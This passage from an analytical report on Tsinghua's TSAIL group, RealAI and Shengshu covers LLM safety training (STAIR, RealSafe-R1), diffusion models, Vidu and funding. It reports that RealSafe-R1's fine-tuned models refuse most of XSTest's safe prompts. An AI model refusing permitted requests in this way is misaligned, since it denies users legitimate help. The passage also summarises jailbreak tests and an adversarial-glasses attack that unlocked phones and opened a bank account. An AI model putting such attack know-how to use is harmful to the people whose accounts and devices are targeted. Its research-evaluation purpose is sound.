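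Zhang and colleagues also ran the same jailbreak test on commercial models of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.38 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.94. Llama with STAIR matched Claude 3.5, but only with the scoring model, which requires extra computation for every answer.

PAIR and PAP predate STAIR, so neither was designed to target its reasoning. An adaptive attack might well lower STAIR's score of 0.88, as adaptive attacks did with the scores of Pang's image defences.

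### RealSafe-R1

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, already writes out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's safety as moderate on its own, comparable to GPT-4o's, and higher with a separate risk control system. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without that system. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was less safe than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

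Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, noticed that R1 often mentioned a risk in its reasoning and then complied anyway. They gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse clearly if it found an obvious risk, and kept 15,000 responses in which it refused. They used these responses to fine-tune five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The method did not use tree search. They expected examples in R1's own style to disturb the models' reasoning less than the short refusals in older safety data.

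The figures below were measured before and after this training. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The refusal rates come from XSTest, which has both safe and unsafe prompts.

| Model size (parameters) | Harmfulness under PAIR jailbreaks | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 86.3% → 86.4% |
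| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 93.7% → 94.9% |
| 8 billion | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 91.3% → 91.7% |
| 14 billion | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 94.9% → 95.9% |
| 32 billion | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 95.9% → 95.7% |

The models became much harder to jailbreak, and their mathematics scores held up. Coding scores fell at all five model sizes, but by less than four percentage points.

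The 7-billion model also refused far more of XSTest's safe prompts after the training, 88.8% compared with 8.4% before. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in refusals "slight", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble dangerous ones (one is about how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program), so the model would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. But it has largely lost the ability to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, probably because all 15,000 training examples end in a refusal. STAIR's training included as many ordinary prompts as safety prompts, which may have prevented this problem, but its main results cover only XSTest's unsafe prompts.

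RealAI published the 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ten days later it was still the only version on the company's account, although it had the worst record on safe prompts.

Dong's staff profile also says that STAIR was "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1". If this refers to RealSafe-R1, the connection is limited, because RealSafe-R1 used STAIR's method of choosing harmful prompts but not its reward or its training on preferred steps.

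### RealAI's products and demonstrations

Zhu, Dong and Zhang Yichi listed RealAI as a second affiliation on the STAIR paper. According to a recruitment notice from RealAI (2025), the company started in July 2018 with the support of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its chief executive, Tian Tian, is a former student of the group.

RealAI became widely known for using a pair of glasses to fool face recognition on phones. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that the company's team printed an adversarial pattern, computed from a photograph of the phone's owner, and attached it to the frames. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked all 19 Android phones within 15 minutes but could not unlock the one iPhone tested, an iPhone 11. The team also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account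 online in the owner's name.

This was good evidence that adversarial examples can work on real products through a real camera, but weaker evidence of the attack's strength. Kang mentions no trial with plain glasses or an ordinary photograph, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the pattern and how much from poor face recognition. The British consumer group Which? has since found poor face recognition to be common. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that Which? lab testers could still get past face unlock on many new phones from major brands, with iPhones and recent Google Pixels among the exceptions.

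The company's business now centres on large models and detecting fake content. Notrice (2024), in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, lists one product line for securing large models and another for detecting AI-generated material. RealAI also sells its own large-model applications, including one for government policy used in Beijing.

According to a short profile of Tian in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), RealAI built a red-team model to run adversarial tests on the main large models on the market. The company then offers customers guardrails to keep a model's output reliable and within the rules. Guardrails are typically filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, but the profile does not explain how RealAI's work.

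The best-documented detection product is RealBelieve, which RealAI released for public testing in June 2024. Sun (2024) explains in *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* that it can check whether a face in a live video stream is genuine. A browser plug-in warns users about probable AI-generated content as they browse, and they can also upload text, images, audio or video for checking. A buyer would need to know how often the detector misses fakes and how often it flags genuine material, but Sun gives neither rate. The claim that it is the world's first real-time detector is not evidence of its accuracy.

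The company's client numbers are also hard to interpret. In April 2024, Notrice reported that RealAI was serving more than 300 leading enterprises, including ministries and banks. Two months later, Tian told Sun that it had served more than 100 clients, and the 2025 recruitment notice mentions several hundred. The figures may be counts of different things, but all come from the company.

RealAI's April 2024 funding round, for an undisclosed amount, included the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. In July 2026 the company completed two more rounds worth several hundred million yuan in total, according to the news report *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026). The investors included a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. RealAI plans to spend most of the money on developing and selling secure large-model systems for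 critical business use.

### Views on AI risk and links to China's safety institutions

At the launch of RealBelieve, Tian told Sun, "If we don't address AI safety now, we may not get another chance." Tian argued that companies could endanger humanity by pushing ahead and neglecting safety, and that progress towards superintelligence requires a comprehensive safety system. Tian also made a commercial argument, that large models had few serious applications because customers could not yet trust them. An AI security company benefits if people believe this, but the argument may still be right.

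The papers Zhu has co-authored deal with nearer-term risks. MultiTrust, for example, warns about medical misinformation, bias in hiring and policing, and leaks of personal data. Because these papers are written by teams, they are only a rough guide to Zhu's own views on more extreme risks.

Tsinghua is central to China's official presence in international AI safety discussions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu became a chief scientist in 2021.

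These connections are between institutions and do not show that TSAIL or RealAI has a role in the association. Singer and colleagues profile four people as the association's builders: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Dong is an assistant professor at the Tsinghua College of AI, which Yao leads. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

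As for standards, Notrice calls RealAI a creator of security standards for the whole AI industry, but does not name one.

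## Diffusion models and the company Shengshu

Shengshu's video generator, Vidu, is a diffusion model. These models were very slow when TSAIL began working on them, and much of the group's research since then has aimed to make them faster.

### How a diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, researchers take an image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The time t runs from 0, where the image is clean, to T, where almost nothing but noise remains. The numbers α_t and σ_t set the amounts of image and noise in the mixture. A neural network takes the mixture and the time as input and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), and the actual noise.

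Suppose a pixel has the value 1, the noise is −0.5, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. The mixture is then 0.5. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the pixel's original value can be recovered as (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.

Generating a new image starts from pure noise. A huge number of images could fit that noise, so the network's best guess at the image is a blurry average of them. The sampler therefore removes only a little noise, runs the network again, and repeats. Each step needs a full run of a large network and cannot begin until the previous one has finished. Early diffusion models typically took about 1,000 steps, while a generative adversarial network, the older type of image generator, needs only one.

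### Fewer steps

In the original sampler, known as DDPM, each step uses the network's guess to work out a slightly cleaner image and then adds a little fresh noise. Researchers usually picked the variance of this noise by hand. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic-DPM*, proved that the best variance has a closed formula, which in simplified notation is

σ*² = v + c²(1 − G)

Here v and c are known constants for each step, and G is the average squared size, per pixel value, of the best possible noise guess. The true noise has an average square of 1. If the noise could be determined exactly from the noisy image, G would be 1 and the second term would vanish. The less precisely it can be determined, the smaller G is and the more randomness the step should add. This amount of randomness is best in the sense that it minimizes the generating process's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the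 noising process.

Estimating G requires no retraining. The user runs an existing network on a small number of noisy images, as few as 10 to 100 per step, and averages the results. Because a real network's predictions are imperfect, Bao and colleagues also proved upper and lower limits for the variance and clipped any estimate outside them. The formula also gives the error from jumping between any two times, so an algorithm can choose the best 50 of 1,000 times. With at most 50 steps, the method matched the image quality of the full process and ran 20 to 80 times faster.

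The group's next method removes the added noise altogether. A trained diffusion model also defines an ordinary differential equation, which describes a smooth path from noise to image:

dx/dt = f(t) x + (g(t)² / 2σ_t) ε_θ(x, t)

The functions f and g come from the noise schedule. Since nothing random happens along the path, a sampler can take longer steps. General-purpose solvers approximate the whole right-hand side, but the first term is only x multiplied by a known function, and mathematicians have long known how to solve that part exactly. *DPM-Solver* (2022) does so and approximates only the part with the network in it. Using λ = log(α/σ) in place of time, the exact solution from time s to a less noisy time t is

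x_t = (α_t/α_s) x_s − α_t ∫ e^(−λ) ε_θ(x_λ, λ) dλ

where the integral runs from λ_s to λ_t. The simplest version of the solver treats the network's guess as constant during the step, which gives

x_t = (α_t/α_s) x_s − σ_t (e^h − 1) ε_θ(x_s, s), with h = λ_t − λ_s

In the one-pixel example, a step to α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28 turns 0.5 into 0.82. Mixing the original pixel with the same noise at the new level gives exactly the same value, since 0.96 × 1 − 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the guess never changed, a step of any length would be exact, so all of the error comes from changes in the guess during the step.

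This simplest version is identical to DDIM, a fast sampler that other researchers had derived differently. The second- and third-order versions need two and three network runs per step, respectively, because they also run the network at extra points within the step to track how the guess is changing. But halving the step length cuts their error to about a quarter and an eighth, respectively, compared with a half for DDIM.

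The table compares the samplers on CIFAR-10 using the same trained network. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower scores are better.

| Sampler | 10 network runs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 278.67 | 137.34 | 32.63 | 3.16 |
| DDPM with Analytic-DPM | 35.03 | 15.35 | 7.34 | 3.84 |
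| DDIM | 13.58 | 6.94 | 4.73 | 3.95 |
| DDIM with Analytic-DPM | 14.74 | 7.20 | 4.28 | 3.86 |
| DPM-Solver | 6.37 | 4.28 | 3.90 (44 runs) | – |

With 10 runs, DPM-Solver's score was less than half of DDIM's. Analytic-DPM greatly improved DDPM but made DDIM slightly worse at 10 and 20 runs. On a different network trained on the same images, DPM-Solver scored 4.70 with 10 runs.

Ten runs did not give full quality, though. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, DPM-Solver scored about 24 with ten runs, far better than DDIM's 67 but behind the 17.6 that DDPM reached with 1,000. The results also depend on how close to zero noise the sampler stops. Stopping ten times closer worsened the ten-run CIFAR-10 score from 6.37 to 11.32 but improved the 20-run score from 4.28 to 3.80. According to the paper, diffusion models were still too slow for real-time use.

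### U-ViT and the similar DiT

In 2022 diffusion models usually used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The group's *All are Worth Words* (2022) replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The design, U-ViT, cuts the noisy image into patches and turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. The time step and any class label or text description also become tokens, and the transformer processes them all together. U-ViT keeps the U-Net's long skip connections, which carry information directly from early layers to late ones. These help because the network has to predict the noise in each pixel, and fine detail can get lost in the middle layers.

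The better-known design of this kind is DiT, the diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie (2022) published that December in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. Shengshu's supporters say that U-ViT came first. A trade-press article about the company, *生数科技拟赴港IPO募资或超5亿美元* (钟, 2026), calls U-ViT a world first.

The dates support the narrower claim, since the group submitted the U-ViT paper on 25 September 2022, nearly three months before DiT appeared. The designs share the main idea, a transformer working on image patches, but DiT stays closer to a standard transformer and has no long skip connections. It also feeds in the time and the class label differently, using them to rescale the numbers inside each layer.

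Peebles and Xie tested U-ViT's approach of adding the time and label as tokens. After 400,000 training steps, their preferred method, adaLN-Zero, had an FID nearly half that of the token approach. The U-ViT team found that a time token worked better than rescaling, but they had tested a simpler form of rescaling in a different network. The best choice probably depends on the rest of the design.

U-ViT and DiT achieved almost the same best score on ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels, 2.29 and 2.27 respectively. U-ViT's score comes from the March 2023 revision of its paper, so it doesn't show that U-ViT reached this quality first.

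"World first" is an overstatement if it means the first diffusion model built on a vision transformer, because the U-ViT paper discusses another, GenViT. U-ViT's earlier date also doesn't show that DiT borrowed from it. DiT had more influence. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, credits the architecture to Peebles and Xie and describes its ability to scale as the foundation for OpenAI's video generator Sora and for Stable Diffusion 3.

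### Using a diffusion model as a classifier

The group also found a way to use diffusion models against adversarial examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given an image depends on the probability of the image given the label, which is what a diffusion model learns when it generates images of a chosen class. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to an image, tell the model that the image shows a cat, and measure how badly it guesses the noise. They repeat this for every other class. The correct label should make the noise easiest to guess. If L_y is the average error for label y and all labels are equally likely beforehand, then

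p(y | x) = exp(−L_y) / Σ_k exp(−L_k)

With two classes and errors of 2 and 3, the first class gets a probability of 73%.

Chen and colleagues expected a diffusion model used as a classifier to be harder to fool than an ordinary classifier, because it has to account for the whole image and not only for what separates the classes. On its own, it reached only 35.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. A mathematically ideal version scored 100%, but it has the test images built in, so a real model can't be expected to match that score.

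Chen and colleagues therefore added a cleaning stage. Before classifying an image, they adjust it in five steps to increase its probability under the diffusion model, changing no pixel value by more than 8. The adjustment uses the normalised momentum from the group's MI-FGSM attack. Robust accuracy rose to 75.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 89.9%.

The best adversarially trained model in the comparison had 70.9% robust accuracy. The test used only 512 images, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the diffusion classifier's lead is not very secure. Its lead was much clearer against an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. The diffusion classifier kept 89.5% accuracy, while the same adversarially trained model fell to 2.9% because it had been trained against a different kind of attack.

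Adaptive attacks had broken several of the group's earlier defences, so the quality of the attack used to test this one matters. Computing exact gradients through all five cleaning steps took too much memory, so the main attack skipped the cleaning stage when it calculated gradients. To check this shortcut, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on a version with one cleaning step. Accuracy was 69.5% under the exact attack and 69.9% under the approximate one. This suggests the shortcut weakened the attack very little, but they never ran the exact attack on the full five-step defence.

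Later work gives some reason for caution. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2.0. But according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models because it fails to get useful gradients from them. This warning concerns defences that use diffusion to clean an image for a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues had used a stronger attack to cut the accuracy of one such defence, DiffPure, from 71.3% to 44.5%. Their own classifier gives much steadier gradients than DiffPure, so the problem may not apply to it, but a good AutoAttack score alone would not be enough to tell.

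The defence is also slow, taking 1.43 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Even that speed requires a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes in a single run. Without it, each image would take nearly ten seconds. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, reports that the diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation as its own method.

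### Shengshu and Vidu

Shengshu started in March 2023. RealAI incubated it with the financial technology company Ant Group and Baidu's venture capital arm, according to 钟. Bao Fan is a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Luo Yihang, who previously ran AI solutions at ByteDance's cloud business, became chief executive around March 2025.

The company unveiled Vidu in April 2024 and opened it to users worldwide that July. A technical report from May 2024 describes a diffusion model that uses U-ViT as its network and can produce up to 16 seconds of high-definition video in a single generation. The report rated Vidu as comparable to Sora, but OpenAI had not yet released Sora to the public, so the comparison was at best with clips OpenAI had chosen to publish.

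Vidu can now make videos from text, from a single image, or from a first and last frame. Its main selling point is "reference-to-video", in which a user uploads pictures of characters, props and settings, and the model keeps them consistent throughout the video. Vidu Q3, released in January 2026, was the newest model in the main series when 钟 wrote in August. At launch it ranked second on a video leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Video models improve quickly, so the January ranking is a poor guide to Vidu's position in December.

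Generating video is even slower, because the network has to process many frames at once. TurboDiffusion, which the group and Shengshu released in December 2025, trains the model to produce a video in a handful of steps. It also speeds up each step by skipping less important parts of the calculation and using less precise numbers. These speed-ups multiply, so cutting 100 network runs to four and making each run five times faster would make generation 125 times faster. The developers report speed-ups of 100 to 200 times on a single graphics card with little loss of quality. Unlike DPM-Solver, TurboDiffusion requires further training of the model.

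In July 2026 Zhu presented Vidu S1, a model for live video calls with an artificial character. According to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), a financial news report, users can direct the character by voice for as long as they like. The video is 960 by 540 pixels and runs at 25 frames per second, or an average of 40 milliseconds per frame, with a maximum of 42 frames per second. These figures are specifications, not the results of an outside test. DPM-Solver could not support this kind of real-time use in 2022. A second real-time model, S2, followed in September.

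S1 can build a character from any starting image, including a photograph of a real person, and give it a custom voice. Impersonation is therefore an obvious risk, and RealAI's detection software is meant to catch this kind of misuse. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require providers to label AI-generated video visibly and in the file's metadata. A label helps only if it survives copying and editing, and it does not show that the person in the photograph agreed to the use of their image. Reference-to-video raises a similar problem with copyright, since users can upload characters that belong to someone else.

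### Robots

Shengshu is also moving into robotics. In April 2026 it released MotuBrain, which it calls a "world action model" and intends as a general-purpose brain for robots. 钟 reports that the model can control different types of robot and carry out long tasks, but gives no success rates.

Luo's explanation is that Vidu and MotuBrain share a "world model", a model of how scenes change over time. To generate a convincing video of a cup falling off a table, a model has to predict where the cup goes. A robot needs similar predictions about the effects of its own movements. The idea is plausible, but a video only has to look right, while a robot that misjudges a cup's position by two centimetres may drop it. Good videos are therefore weak evidence that MotuBrain works, and success rates on real robots would be much stronger.

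### Funding and the possible listing

Shengshu raised close to 6 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to 钟:

| Month | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A+ | over 600 million yuan | Xinglian Capital (星连资本) |
| April | B | nearly 2 billion yuan | Alibaba Cloud |
| July | B+ | US$500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) | not given |

The April round valued the company at more than US$2 billion. Shengshu had become a joint-stock company at the end of March, a usual step before listing in China.

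In August, Bloomberg reported that Shengshu was considering a listing in Hong Kong. According to 信報財經新聞's *新股IPO丨AI視頻平台生數科技據悉考慮來港上市 阿里持股*, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company was working with two Chinese investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, and hoped to raise more than US$500 million, possibly in 2027. Shengshu and both banks declined to comment, and 钟 adds that the size and timing could still change.

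Its rivals have similar plans. PixVerse, another Chinese video generator, was reportedly aiming to list in Hong Kong as early as 2026. Kling, the video business of the short-video company Kuaishou, has chosen banks for a Hong Kong listing that could raise at least US$1 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Kling had already raised US$2.8 billion from investors including Alibaba, which has also backed Vidu.
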